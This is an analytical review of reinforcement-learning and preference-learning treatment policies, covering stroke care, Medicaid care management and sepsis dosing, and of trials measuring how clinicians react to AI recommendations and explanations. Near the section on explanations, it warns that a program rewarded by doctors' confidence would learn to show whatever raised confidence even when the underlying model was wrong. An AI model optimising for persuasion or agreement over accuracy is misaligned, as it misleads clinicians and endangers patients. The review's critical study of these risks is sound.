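−(scale score)/6 − 0.3 if the patient died + 0.1 if the score was 0 or 1

The learned policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors' decisions under fitted Q evaluation (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty of 0.2 for patients whose condition worsened sharply within 72 hours raised the advantage to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

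Rhee suspected that these figures partly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's score from 743 facts known before treatment, then replaced the final reward with

−(actual score − predicted score)/6

For example, the model might predict a score of 4 for a patient who scores 3, and a score of 1 for a patient who scores 2. The unadjusted rewards are −0.50 and −0.33, so the second patient gets the higher reward despite doing worse than predicted. The adjusted rewards are +0.17 and −0.17.

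| Final reward | Without the penalty for early worsening | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | +0.0069 | +0.0101 |
| Adjusted for expected outcome | +0.0033 | −0.0065 |

When Rhee also adjusted the early penalty for the patient's expected risk of worsening, the advantage was 0.0025, with a 95% range from −0.0024 to 0.0075. When the outcome was disability after one year, an apparent advantage of 0.0133 fell to −0.0004.

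In the published results, only three of the study's 14 reward designs showed a gain distinguishable from zero, and all three used unadjusted outcomes. Rhee tested the adjustments with only one learning method, conservative Q-learning.

Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*, meaning that the reward carries information about how ill the patient already was. Subtracting a prediction made before treatment changes the value of every treatment for that patient by the same amount, so with perfect estimates, the difference between two policies would not change. The drop therefore points to errors in the original estimates. The evaluation network may have credited treatments for differences in outcome that were due to severity. Rhee's comparison also changed more than one thing, because the prediction model used many facts that the policy's 421 features left out, and the adjusted reward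 dropped the separate terms for death and good recovery.

Rhee estimates that the adjustment could also remove up to 27% of a real benefit, so the true effect behind the 0.0033 could be as high as about 0.0045. Both figures are tiny, since one point on the disability scale is worth 0.167. Even the best three-month result, 0.0101, amounts to 0.06 of a point. The small p-values also overstate the evidence, because they come from 15 training runs that reused the same patients.

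The E-value, a common check for hidden confounding, did not reveal the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Rhee obtained an E-value of 18.37 for the 0.0101 advantage, which would normally suggest a robust finding. But Rhee used a non-standard conversion, and counting the 15 runs as independent would have raised the E-value to 302 without any new evidence.

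Reward decomposition would not have revealed the problem either. It can show that a matching bonus outweighs predicted harm, because a reader can see that the bonus is not a health outcome. In the stroke study, however, it would have attributed most of the policy's advantage to less disability after three months. That breakdown would have accurately described the score, and clinicians would have had no reason to object to it. Rhee found the weakness only by changing the reward and estimating the advantage again.

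## Grading care teams and a learned policy with the same outcome model

Rhee's stroke study suggests that a model's estimates of treatment effects can partly reflect how ill the patients already were. This error also matters when researchers use a model to judge people's decisions. In their 2026 preprint on Medicaid care management, Basu and colleagues trained a model to predict each patient's risk under every available type of service. They used its predictions to grade the choices made by care teams and by PEARL, a policy learned from records of the same population. By this standard, the teams chose poorly for 27.0% of patients and PEARL for 2.0%.

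Auditing decisions this way takes little staff time, because a model can grade thousands of them without anyone reading a chart. *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning* (2025) also proposes using causal models to measure the quality of clinicians' decisions and to coach them. But the grades are unreliable if the model's predictions are inaccurate.

The PEARL study covered 34,971 patents between the 70th and 90th percentiles of predicted risk, with an average age of 36. The researchers used 27,976 patients for training and 6,995 for testing. Care teams chose among 14 types of service. Help with access to care made up 52.5% of their choices and mental health referrals 27.8%, while food, housing and other social services together made up 2.6%.

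### Training on preferences

The earlier Waymark systems learned action values from rewards, whereas PEARL learns from pairs of options, one labelled "preferred" and the other "rejected". The method, direct preference optimisation, comes from work on language models, where people pick the better of two answers. PEARL is much simpler than a language model and uses a patient's features to assign a probability to each type of service.

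For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−w log σ( β [ log(π(preferred)/π_b(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π_b(rejected)) ] )

π is PEARL's probability for an option and π_b is the care teams' probability. The weight *w* reflects how much the pair should count, β is 0.10, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. PEARL starts as a copy of the teams' behaviour, so the bracketed term starts at zero and the quantity at 0.693. If PEARL raises the preferred option from 10% to 15% and cuts the rejected one from 20% to 10%, the bracketed term rises to 1.10 and the quantity falls to 0.640.

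PEARL's probabilities therefore depend on how often teams used a service and how often it was the preferred option in similar pairs, and they are not forecasts. An explanation such as "this service ranks first because it has the lowest risk of admission" would describe the outcome model used to grade PEARL, but PEARL might have ranked the service first for another reason.

When PEARL's preference is weak, it defaults to the teams' usual choice. The published procedure sets the cut-off for a weak preference where the estimated event rate is highest, which is presumably a mistake, since a lower rate is better.

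### Pairs built from enrolment dates

Patients who receive a service usually differ from those who don't, so Basu and colleagues compared the same patients before and after an administrative change, a design they call a within-patient administrative discontinuity. The main source was an accountable care organisation, a group of providers responsible for the cost and quality of its patients' care. It enrolled patients in stages, in an order that was supposed to depend on data feeds and staff training rather than health. Each comparison used 90 days without care management and 90 days with it.

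| Before enrolment | During care management | Use in training | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute event | No event | Full weight | 622 |
| No event | No event | Half weight | 1,085 |
| Either | Acute event | Discarded | 0 |

An acute event is an unplanned hospital admission or an avoidable emergency visit. In every pair the researchers kept, the preferred option is the service that staff recorded and the rejected option is no care management. Suppose a woman goes to the emergency department before enrolment, then gets housing assistance and stays well. Her pair ranks housing assistance above no care management, but it doesn't show that housing assistance was better for her than a mental health referral. The half-weight pairs are even weaker evidence, because those patients had no acute event in either period.

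PEARL has to rely mainly on a second set of pairs to learn which service suits which patient. Each pair matches two patients with similar records, one who had an acute event and one who did not, and the service given to the patient without the event is labeled as preferred. These pairs compare different people, so they reintroduce the confounding that the within-patient design was meant to remove. The study's supplement gives the number of these pairs as 14,380 in one place and 30,021 in another.

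The labels are also noisy. Suppose 4% of patients have an event with service A and 6% with service B. Among matched pairs in which only one patient has an event, the labels favour A 61% of the time and B, the worse service, 39% of the time. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) examined the effect of noisy labels in a maternal health phone programme. As judged by a language model, a method designed to withstand noise won 43.2% of comparisons with no added noise and 28.8% with a lot of added noise.

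### The Intervention Misalignment Index

The outcome model gives m(x, a), the predicted probability that a patient with record *x* will have an acute event within 90 days if she receives service *a*. A decision counts as misaligned if

m(x, chosen service) − minₐ m(x, a) ≥ 0.02

The index is the share of patients with a misaligned decision. The predictions below are invented.

| Service | Predicted risk | Gap from the lowest | Misaligned at 2 points | Misaligned at 1 point |
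|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health referral | 6.0% | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Chronic disease management | 5.0% | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Housing assistance | 3.5% | 0 | No | No |

About 4.1% of the whole cohort had an acute event in 90 days, so 2 points is about half the average risk. If a patient's predicted risk is below 2% with the chosen service, the decision can't count as misaligned, however poor it was. The index therefore mostly reflects decisions about patients at higher risk, which makes comparisons between groups hard to interpret. The teams' index was 20.3% for Black patients, 16.5% for Hispanic patients and 30.8% for everyone else, including people whose race nobody had recorded. Teams may have chosen better for Black and Hispanic patients, or the model may have predicted lower risks for them.

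| Policy | How it learned | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the lowest predicted risk | 0.0% |
| PEARL, best version | Preference pairs, with equal weight for each demographic group | 2.0% |
| Imitation | Copies the preferred services only | 4.4% |
| Observational preference training | Preference pairs from ordinary records | 20.4% |
| Care teams | – | 27.0% |
| Conservative Q-learning | Offline reinforcement learning | 32.0% |
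| PEARL, full mixture | Preference pairs, without equal weighting | 38.7% |
| PEARL, base version | Preference pairs, without equal weighting | 42.4% |

The index ignores how far each gap exceeds 2 points. A policy with a 10-point gap for one patient in ten scores 10% and adds 1 point to the average risk, while a policy with a 2-point gap for four patients in ten scores 40% but adds only 0.8 points. This may be why conservative Q-learning had a worse index than observational preference training but a lower estimated event rate (3.4% against 4.4%).

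### Where the improvement came from

Imitation accounts for most of the gain, lowering the index by 22.6 points compared with 25.0 for the best version of PEARL. Basu and colleagues conclude that the within-patient design produced most of the improvement and that preference training added the rest. Only one of the three versions supports the claim about preference training, since the other two scored 34 and 38 points worse than imitation. The researchers attribute those worse scores to the lack of equal weighting between groups. But the best version also has a different name and perhaps a different design. It is a "router", which normally sends each patient to one of several smaller models, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the weighting.

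The supplement also includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, PEARL's index can't be higher than the teams'. In the test, two of the three versions had a higher index than the teams. The proof starts from the claim that preferred services have better results on average across the training pairs and concludes that PEARL does at least as well for every kind of patient, which doesn't follow from an average.

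It is puzzling that copying staff scores better than staff themselves (4.4% against 27.0%). The within-patient design was meant to select services that worked by discarding those followed by an acute event, but no pairs met the condition for removal, so it discarded nothing. The "preferred" services were therefore just the ones staff had recorded for those patients.

The imitator may choose the most common service for each kind of patient, as the Chalmers group's arthritis policy did, and the outcome model may score common services higher. Alternatively, staff may have chosen differently during the enrolment period. The researchers could check by training the same imitator on a random sample of ordinary staff decisions. If it also scored about 4%, the enrolment dates would have had very little effect on the score.

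### Six tests of the enrolment dates

The within-patient comparison works only if the timing of enrolment was unrelated to health. Basu and colleagues planned six falsification tests of this assumption before they looked at the test patients.

Four checks gave the hoped-for result. Patients' recorded characteristics were fairly similar across the periods. The largest difference was 0.143 standard deviations, below the limit of 0.20 but above 0.10, so the researchers added each patient's recent health trend to the analysis. Past health outcomes didn't predict whether an administrative change would follow, and recent health trends didn't predict its timing. Prescriptions and primary care visits didn't jump at enrolment either, which suggests that care management was the main change.

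The fifth test compared the estimated effect of care management in two settings, staged enrolment and gaps in Medicaid coverage. The estimates differed by 58.5%, more than the 20% limit. For example, if the estimated fall in acute events was 10 points in one setting, it might be only about 4 in the other. Following their plan, the researchers kept only the staged-enrolment pairs for the main analysis.

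Setting aside patients who lost Medicaid coverage made the sixth test impossible. That test would have compared patients moving into care management with patients moving out of it, to separate the effect of care from changes over time. Staged enrolment only moves patients into care, so the patients who lost coverage were the only ones moving out. If patients tend to enrol soon after a crisis and then recover, their recovery will appear as a benefit of care management.

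Judging by the raw counts, something like this seems to have happened. Before enrolment, 622 of the 1,707 periods (36%) included an acute event, almost nine times the cohort's rate. During care management none did, although about 70 would have at the cohort's usual rate. The supplement's expected number is 26, but this is based on the 622 full-weight pairs, which by definition have no event during care management. Basu and colleagues suggest that care management effectively suppresses acute events in this group.

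Randomised studies make a fall from 36% to zero very hard to believe. In *Utilization by High-Cost, High-Need Medicaid Patients Receiving Social Worker Care Coordination* (2026), patients randomly assigned to a social worker had more hospital admissions, with no difference in emergency visits or costs. Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) evaluated a programme that used causal machine learning to choose which patients to target. Thirty-day readmissions were 7.7% in the intervention group and 8.2% in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The zero is more likely to be explained by selection or missing records. For example, staff may have enrolled patients because of a recent event, or claims from the later period may have been incomplete.

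Even if all six tests had gone well, they would have supported only a comparison between care management and no care management. Staff still decided which service each patient received.

### An answer key made of predictions

The oracle scores 0% because it always chooses whatever the outcome model ranks best, and it would do so even if the model's predictions were random. PEARL's 2.0% therefore shows that PEARL usually agrees with the outcome model to within 2 points. The score doesn't use the test patients' actual outcomes.

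In pairs of patients where only one had an acute event, the model assigned that patient the higher risk 74% of the time. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its predictions, was 0.035. Predicting 4.1% for everyone would score about 0.039, so the model is only modestly better. Both figures measure accuracy only for the services that patients actually received, but to grade a decision, the model has to predict what would have happened with a different one.

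Small errors in these predictions can make the index large. Suppose all 14 services are equally good, but the model's predicted risk for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest of the 14 predictions will usually be below the true risk by chance. If staff pick a service at random, their choice will appear at least 2 points worse than the best for about 38% of patients. A policy that learned the same errors would have a much lower index.

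PEARL and the outcome model learned from the same training patients, who provided little data on social services. If staff gave these services to 2.6% of the training patients, that is about 730 people spread over six services, of whom around 30 would have had an acute event. A trial would need almost 1,200 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall in risk from 4.1% to 2.1%. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that predictions for social services rely heavily on extrapolation for 15.7% of patients.

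Hidden confounding can make good decisions look like mistakes. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 300 are in a crisis that nobody recorded. Staff refer those 300 to mental health services, and 10% of them have an acute event, but 14% would have had one if staff had helped them with access to care instead. The other 700 get help with access to care, and 3% have an event. From these records, the model will predict a risk of 10% with a referral and 3% without one. It will mark all 300 referrals as misaligned, giving the teams an index of 30%. A policy that gave all 1,000 patients help with access to care would score 0%, but 12 more people would have an acute event.

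The teams' index also depends on which features the model uses. For the same team decisions, it was 54.6% with only demographic features, 46.8% with only clinical features, and 27.0% with both. It could be lower still if the model included an unrecorded factor that staff knew about.

### Three thresholds that don't fit together

Basu and colleagues chose 2 points as the smallest difference that matters clinically, then tried two other thresholds.

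| Smallest gap that counts | PEARL's index |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 81.3% |
| 2 points | 2.0% |
| 5 points | 2.9% |

At 1 point, PEARL's index is higher than the care teams'. The researchers class this as a major sensitivity finding but describe the extra mismatches as clinically negligible. One point is about a quarter of the average risk, and across 6,995 patients it would mean 70 acute events.

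More seriously, the three figures contradict each other. Anyone whose gap is at least 5 points also has a gap of at least 2, so the index can't rise from 2.0% to 2.9% when the threshold rises. Retraining can't explain the increase, because the researchers describe this as a re-evaluation of the same trained policy.

The 81.3% is also hard to reconcile with PEARL's estimated event rate. If four in five patients could have had a service with a predicted risk at least 1 percentage point lower, PEARL's average predicted risk would be at least 0.8 points above the oracle's. The reported rates are only 0.1 points apart, at 2.7% for PEARL and 2.6% for the oracle. These are doubly robust estimates, so they needn't match the model's predictions exactly, but their corrections for recorded outcomes would have to cancel almost all of the difference.

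Another analysis in the supplement used the same 1-point threshold and 60-day minimum period as the first row, and its index was about 2%. A flow diagram there gives the care teams' index as 10.0% instead of 27.0%. Some of these figures probably come from different versions of the analysis.

### Eighteen nearly identical policies

The supplement lists 20 sensitivity analyses, 18 of which required retraining PEARL. The researchers varied the minimum length of the comparison periods, the time allowed for an acute event, the patient features, the type of administrative change and β. In all 18, the index was between 1.99% and 2.04%, a range of about four patients in a test set of 6,995 people.

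Basu and colleagues read this as stability, but several of the changes should have made a visible difference. Counting events over 30 days instead of 90 would remove some of the events before enrolment, which would change the weights of those pairs. Training only on gaps in coverage would replace 1,707 pairs with 221 different ones, from a setting where care management had a very different estimated effect.

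The within-patient pairs may have too little influence to matter, since the cross-patient pairs outnumber them by at least eight to one. In that case, the enrolment dates can't explain PEARL's advantage. Or the new settings may never have reached the final model. The table of individual analyses lists "primary reported" in the results column for all 18, although the researchers state in a note below it that they completed the retraining. Under either explanation, the 18 results provide roughly as much evidence as one.

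The researchers could test the first explanation by retraining PEARL with the preferred and rejected labels swapped at random. If the index stayed near 2%, it would not depend on which member of each pair is labeled preferred.

One analysis that needed no retraining, which varied the cap on patients' weights, did change the results. The researchers normally used a cap of 10 when estimating event rates. PEARL's estimated rate rose from 2.7% to 4.3% with a cap of 5 and to 3.9% with a cap of 20. The researchers call these changes small in the supplement, but they are increases of 59% and 44%, well over the 25% threshold set in advance for moderate sensitivity. They report that PEARL still did better than the care teams.

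### What people can see that a model can't

In the chart review for the earlier SARSA study, Basu's coders could notice if the notes on a visit didn't match the service staff had recorded. The outcome model can't detect such mismatches, so its grades for the teams are based on the recorded labels.

A reviewer can't see a 2-point difference in risk. It means two fewer acute events among 100 patients, and no single chart shows which two were avoided. A model trained on enough comparable patients could detect the difference, even when it comes from a mistake that most clinicians make and that a reviewer with the same training would approve. So a reviewer's disagreement with the index doesn't show which of them is right.

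The index also gives no reasons. It can mark a referral as misaligned without showing whether the patient needed food, housing or treatment for asthma, or whether the lower prediction for another service was based on 2,000 past patients or 20. A chart reviewer can give a reason, but it may differ from what led the policy to its recommendation.

Researchers could use each method to check the other. They could sample decisions that the index does and doesn't mark as misaligned, then show clinicians the patient's full chart with the chosen service and the model's alternative in random order. If clinicians preferred the alternative equally often in both groups, the flags would need support from a trial before anyone used them to coach staff. If clinicians kept rejecting the alternative for the same reason, such as the patient having already refused it, researchers would need to add that information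 to the model.

Clinicians' overrides of an AI system can also serve as training data, and *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats them as preferences. When a clinician replaces one service with another, the resulting pair provides a comparison between two real services, which PEARL's within-patient pairs lack. The clinician's choice also reflects their habits and mistakes, and the override alone doesn't show whether the patient did better.

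Actual outcomes provide a check on both people and models. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, a study of Medicaid patients, counted real acute care visits under two ways of deciding whom to contact first. Contacting the patients with the greatest predicted benefit led to fewer visits than contacting those at greatest risk. The study was a prospective cohort study, not a randomised trial, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the result. However, the outcome didn't come from the model that chose the patients.

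Waymark has also registered a trial of *CITE*, a tool that compares an AI-generated care plan with published evidence and flags safety hazards for the clinician. Clinicians who don't know what the tool flagged will decide which hazards are real. The researchers will then measure how many of these the tool detected and how often it flagged a hazard that wasn't real. They will also count the alerts and record how often clinicians accept them. The trial had not started recruiting when Waymark registered it.

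## What clinicians do when a recommendation comes with an explanation

Clinicians can override a recommendation, so its effect on patients depends partly on how they respond to it. Several research groups have tested these responses by showing intensive care staff the doses recommended by the AI Clinician, or by systems designed to resemble it, along with reasons for those doses.

These experiments measure four easily confused outcomes: whether clinicians like an explanation, whether it makes them follow the advice more often, whether they follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong (appropriate reliance), and whether they spot that a particular recommendation is wrong. One outcome does not guarantee another. For example, a doctor can find a chart helpful and still ignore the recommended dose, or recognise a dangerous dose without looking at the chart.

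### Four displays of one sepsis system

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician using records from 18,143 patients and showed it to 24 intensive care clinicians at one US academic hospital system. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior grade. Over Zoom, each clinician thought aloud while working through four cases from real patient records, deciding whether to increase, decrease or maintain each patient's fluids and vasopressor.

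For one patient, the clinicians saw only the medical data. For the others, they also saw one of three displays:

- a sentence stating the recommended doses
- the sentence and a chart of the five variables that contributed most to the patient's classification
- the sentence and a bar chart ranking five treatments by estimated value, with colours showing how often clinicians had given each one to similar patients

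The feature chart used Shapley values to show why the patient belonged to one of the AI Clinician's 750 groups, but not why the system preferred one dose to another for that group. One doctor asked "why a low [blood urea nitrogen] would lead to starting fluids and not vasopressors," which the chart could not explain, and rejected the advice.

Clinicians still rated the system 0.83 points more useful with the feature chart than with the plain sentence, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher, both on seven-point scales. The ranked list produced no statistically clear gain on either scale. Clinicians' ratings of confidence in their own decisions did not differ significantly across the four conditions. They rated patients 1.08 points more difficult to treat when they saw the ranked list than when they had no AI. The displays always appeared in the same order, with the ranked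 list last, so practice or fatigue could explain some of these differences.

The explanations had little visible effect on agreement. Clinicians chose exactly what the system recommended about 42% of the time with each display, compared with 33% when they had not seen the recommendation. Each condition had only 24 decisions, so the difference is roughly two decisions. A match also does not prove that the recommendation influenced the clinician, because for two of the four patients it was the same as the choice most attending physicians made without the AI.

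The recordings were more informative than the match rates. Seven clinicians ignored the system throughout, three either accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two accepted some part of every recommendation. The other twelve negotiated, which means they weighed parts of a recommendation separately or adapted them. In 14 of their 36 decisions, they took the advice on one treatment but not the other. Some changed the dose, and some postponed a step. One doctor, for example, planned to give fluids first and add the recommended vasopressor within a couple of hours if the fluids did not work. Negotiators gave the system an average usefulness rating of 4.6, compared with 2.8 among the rest. Seniority did not explain the pattern, since both clinicians who always accepted something were attending physicians.

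The ranked list helped some clinicians negotiate. One had intended to restart a vasopressor but chose fluids after seeing that few colleagues would have restarted it. Another, however, was "highly suspect of what other people do". The list combined estimated values with colleagues' habits, so the study cannot show which changed clinicians' minds. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a later study of sepsis decisions, found that showing what other clinicians had done, especially when most had agreed, led many participants to question their first choice.

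Some objections were unrelated to the quality of the explanation. A clinician compared one of the system's dose levels, 75 mL of fluid over four hours, to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven participants wanted to examine the patient next, for example by ultrasound, and they trusted what they would find more than the system's data.

The study measured whether clinicians liked and followed the system's recommendations. The researchers chose moments when the system's advice differed from common practice, and nobody established whether the advice or the common practice was right.

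### The effect of an explanation on the dose

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, including some of the AI Clinician's developers, tested a larger group of 86 intensive care doctors. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for 12 patients. Depending on the case, the doctor saw only the medical data, the range of doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much the extra information changed the dose.

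| Information added to the medical data | Average shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

AI advice shifted doses significantly with or without an explanation, while seeing other doctors' doses did not. Adding the explanation had no measurable further effect. Shifts in either direction were counted, so the result does not show that the advice improved the doses.

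The explanation was weak because it only listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the group average. Heart rate could appear on the list because it was typical of the group, even if it had no bearing on the dose. Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that feature importance is a basic kind of explanation, and the result does not rule out an effect from a better one.

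Doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 out of 5 on average, and senior doctors rated it at 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice. Asking doctors which explanations they found useful would therefore not have shown a developer which ones affected prescriptions.

Designing explanations around such ratings also risks favouring plausible explanations over faithful ones. In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) built a program that used reinforcement learning to choose what evidence to show doctors about a model of heart failure risk. Its reward was the doctor's confidence in the model. Among the 14 doctors who took part, the longest set of general evidence produced less confidence than some shorter ones, and machine learning specialists predicted the doctors' reactions poorly.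 These are useful warnings for designers, but a program with this reward would learn to show whatever raised confidence, even if the risk model were wrong.

### How agreement can rise without better decisions

In an invented example, a system recommends one of two treatments to doctors for each of 100 patients. It is right for 50 patients and wrong for the other 50. Without an explanation, doctors follow 30 of the right recommendations and 20 of the wrong ones. They also choose correctly when they reject the other 30 wrong recommendations, so they make 60 correct decisions in total.

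| Display | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Overall agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50% | 60 |
| Persuasive explanation | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70% | 60 |
| Informative explanation | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement by 20 percentage points, whether the advice is good or bad. Doctors make ten more correct decisions when the system is right and ten fewer when it is wrong, so patients are no better off. The explanation would still look like a success in a study that measured only agreement.

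The informative explanation helps doctors tell good advice from bad. It produces 20 more correct decisions, but overall agreement stays at 50%, so the same study would report no effect. The unchanged match rates in the first sepsis study and the similar dose shifts in the second therefore do not prove that the explanations were useless. To find out, the researchers would have needed to know which recommendations were good.

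A persuasive explanation can help if the system is usually right. If the system were right for 80 of the 100 patients, and doctors followed good and bad advice at the same rates as in the table, the explanation would raise the number of correct decisions from 60 to 72. The gain would come entirely from the system's accuracy, and doctors would be no better at recognising its mistakes.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

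The Imperial College London group behind the prescribing experiment then studied how doctors handle mistakes, using a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of them looked.

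Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Doctors also had to decide whether they would stop the AI from giving its recommended doses automatically.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The 92% reported for unsafe advice in the study's abstract also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the AI. Requests for senior help rose from 40% before the AI's advice to 57% after unsafe advice. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then argued up to three times for the opposite decision. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted a recommendation they had planned to stop.

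A doctor could stop an unsafe dose and still be influenced by it. The researchers measured influence as

(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

A doctor who first chose a vasopressor dose of 0.10, saw a recommendation of 0.50 and settled on 0.20 would have an influence score of 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way to the recommendation. She would have this score even if she refused to let the AI give 0.50. The scores for safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly. On average, vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, partly because the unsafe recommendations were far from normal practice. The doctors whose doses moved most tended to ask for senior help, which could have corrected some of these changes.

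Every recommendation appeared on the same screen as four explanations: how much better the system rated its choice than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important features, and the three past cases that had most influenced training. Doctors rated explanations in general at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the past cases at only 1.4. As before, their ratings did not match their behaviour, measured here by how often they looked at each explanation.

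Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) compared with 704 for safe advice. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not clearly protect doctors from unsafe advice.

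The explanations could do little to help doctors spot unsafe doses because, for each patient, the researchers used the same explanations with the safe and unsafe doses. They did this to keep the experiment simple and list it as a limitation. The study also had no group without explanations, so the 83% measures how well doctors spot extreme doses but not whether the explanations helped.

### Advice scored by an expert panel

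Most real errors are less obvious than a gross overdose. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested such errors with 228 US critical care physicians and six difficult cases. Several of the researchers had worked on the 2023 display study. This time, the system found 100 similar past patients, compared death rates under each treatment and ranked the treatments by risk, without using reinforcement learning.

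Five intensive care specialists scored every possible treatment for each case without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers counted the highest-scoring treatments as optimal. They randomly assigned each physician to one of three displays: a single recommended treatment, two or three low-risk options to consider, or one to three high-risk options to avoid. Each physician also made one decision without the AI.

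| Display | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The advice was poor, but physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than if they had simply followed it. They also did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No display led to significantly better or worse decisions than having no AI, although the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077). The short list of options, the display most like a ranked recommendation, left decisions almost unchanged. Some physicians complained that the list offered conflicting treatments with similar confidence.

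Showing physicians a single recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Many physicians given poor advice chose a neighbouring option, such as the recommended fluids with a different vasopressor plan. These neighbouring choices were optimal far more often than choices further from the recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that surprising advice made physicians reconsider the case. With only six cases, the result may also depend on how close the best treatments happened to be to the recommended ones, and the researchers added the analysis of neighbouring choices after collecting the data.

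The study measured whether clinicians followed the advice and whether they relied on it appropriately, but all three displays gave advice based on the same model, and the study did not isolate the effect of an explanation. As the table shows, the other sepsis experiments did not isolate it either.

| Experiment | Compared advice with and without an explanation | Liking | Following | Appropriate reliance | Spotting wrong advice |
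|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nagendran and colleagues, prescribing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nagendran and colleagues and Festor and colleagues, simulation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for extreme errors | Yes |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | No | Comments only | Yes | Yes | No |

The other experiments either varied the explanation or had a standard for a correct decision, but *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021) did both in a study of antidepressants. Five specialists identified the best and worst drugs for each hypothetical patient. Clinicians then saw correct and incorrect recommendations with different kinds of explanation, alongside a list of the top five treatments. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the explanations did not protect clinicians from the incorrect recommendations.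 Choosing an antidepressant from a written case is slower and simpler than adjusting doses over several days, so the result may not apply to sepsis treatment.

### The risk of following half a plan

The negotiation that researchers saw in the sepsis studies can cause trouble when one recommendation depends on the next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, represent partial adherence as a mixture of two policies:

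π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

Here π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is the clinician's usual policy, and θ is the probability of following the recommendation. They prove that the mixture can perform better or worse than both policies, and that even rare departures from the advice can greatly worsen performance.

Suppose a doctor normally gives fluids to a patient, who then has an 84% chance of survival. The system recommends withholding fluids now and starting a vasopressor four hours later, which would raise the chance to 88%. If the doctor withholds fluids but doesn't start the vasopressor, the chance falls to 70%. A doctor who follows each recommendation half the time will give fluids in half of cases, with 84% survival. In the other half, the doctor will start the vasopressor only half the time, so survival will average 79%. Overall survival will be 81.5%, which is lower than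 with either usual care or the full plan.

In this example, recommending the new plan makes sense only if the doctor will follow the second step at least 78% of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose accounting for expected adherence when calculating recommendations. It could also help to tell the doctor that the first step is a good idea only if the second one follows. None of the displays in the sepsis experiments was designed to test this.

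The model takes departures from the advice as given, whatever their cause. A doctor who rejects the plan because she notices something missing from the record may well improve the outcome, so θ alone cannot predict the effect of a real system.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, health professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* cites 2022 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under which treatment systems such as the AI Clinician count as medical devices. The FDA can revise such guidance, so developers need to check the current version.

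The condition concerns whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, not whether clinicians do so or make better decisions as a result. The sepsis experiments suggest that even making this review possible is difficult. A doctor who sees that low urine output placed a patient in a certain group still can't check why the system prefers a particular dose for that group. The ranked bar chart came closer to allowing review, because a doctor could notice that the top treatment was rare, but she could not tell whether confounding explained the treatment's good results.

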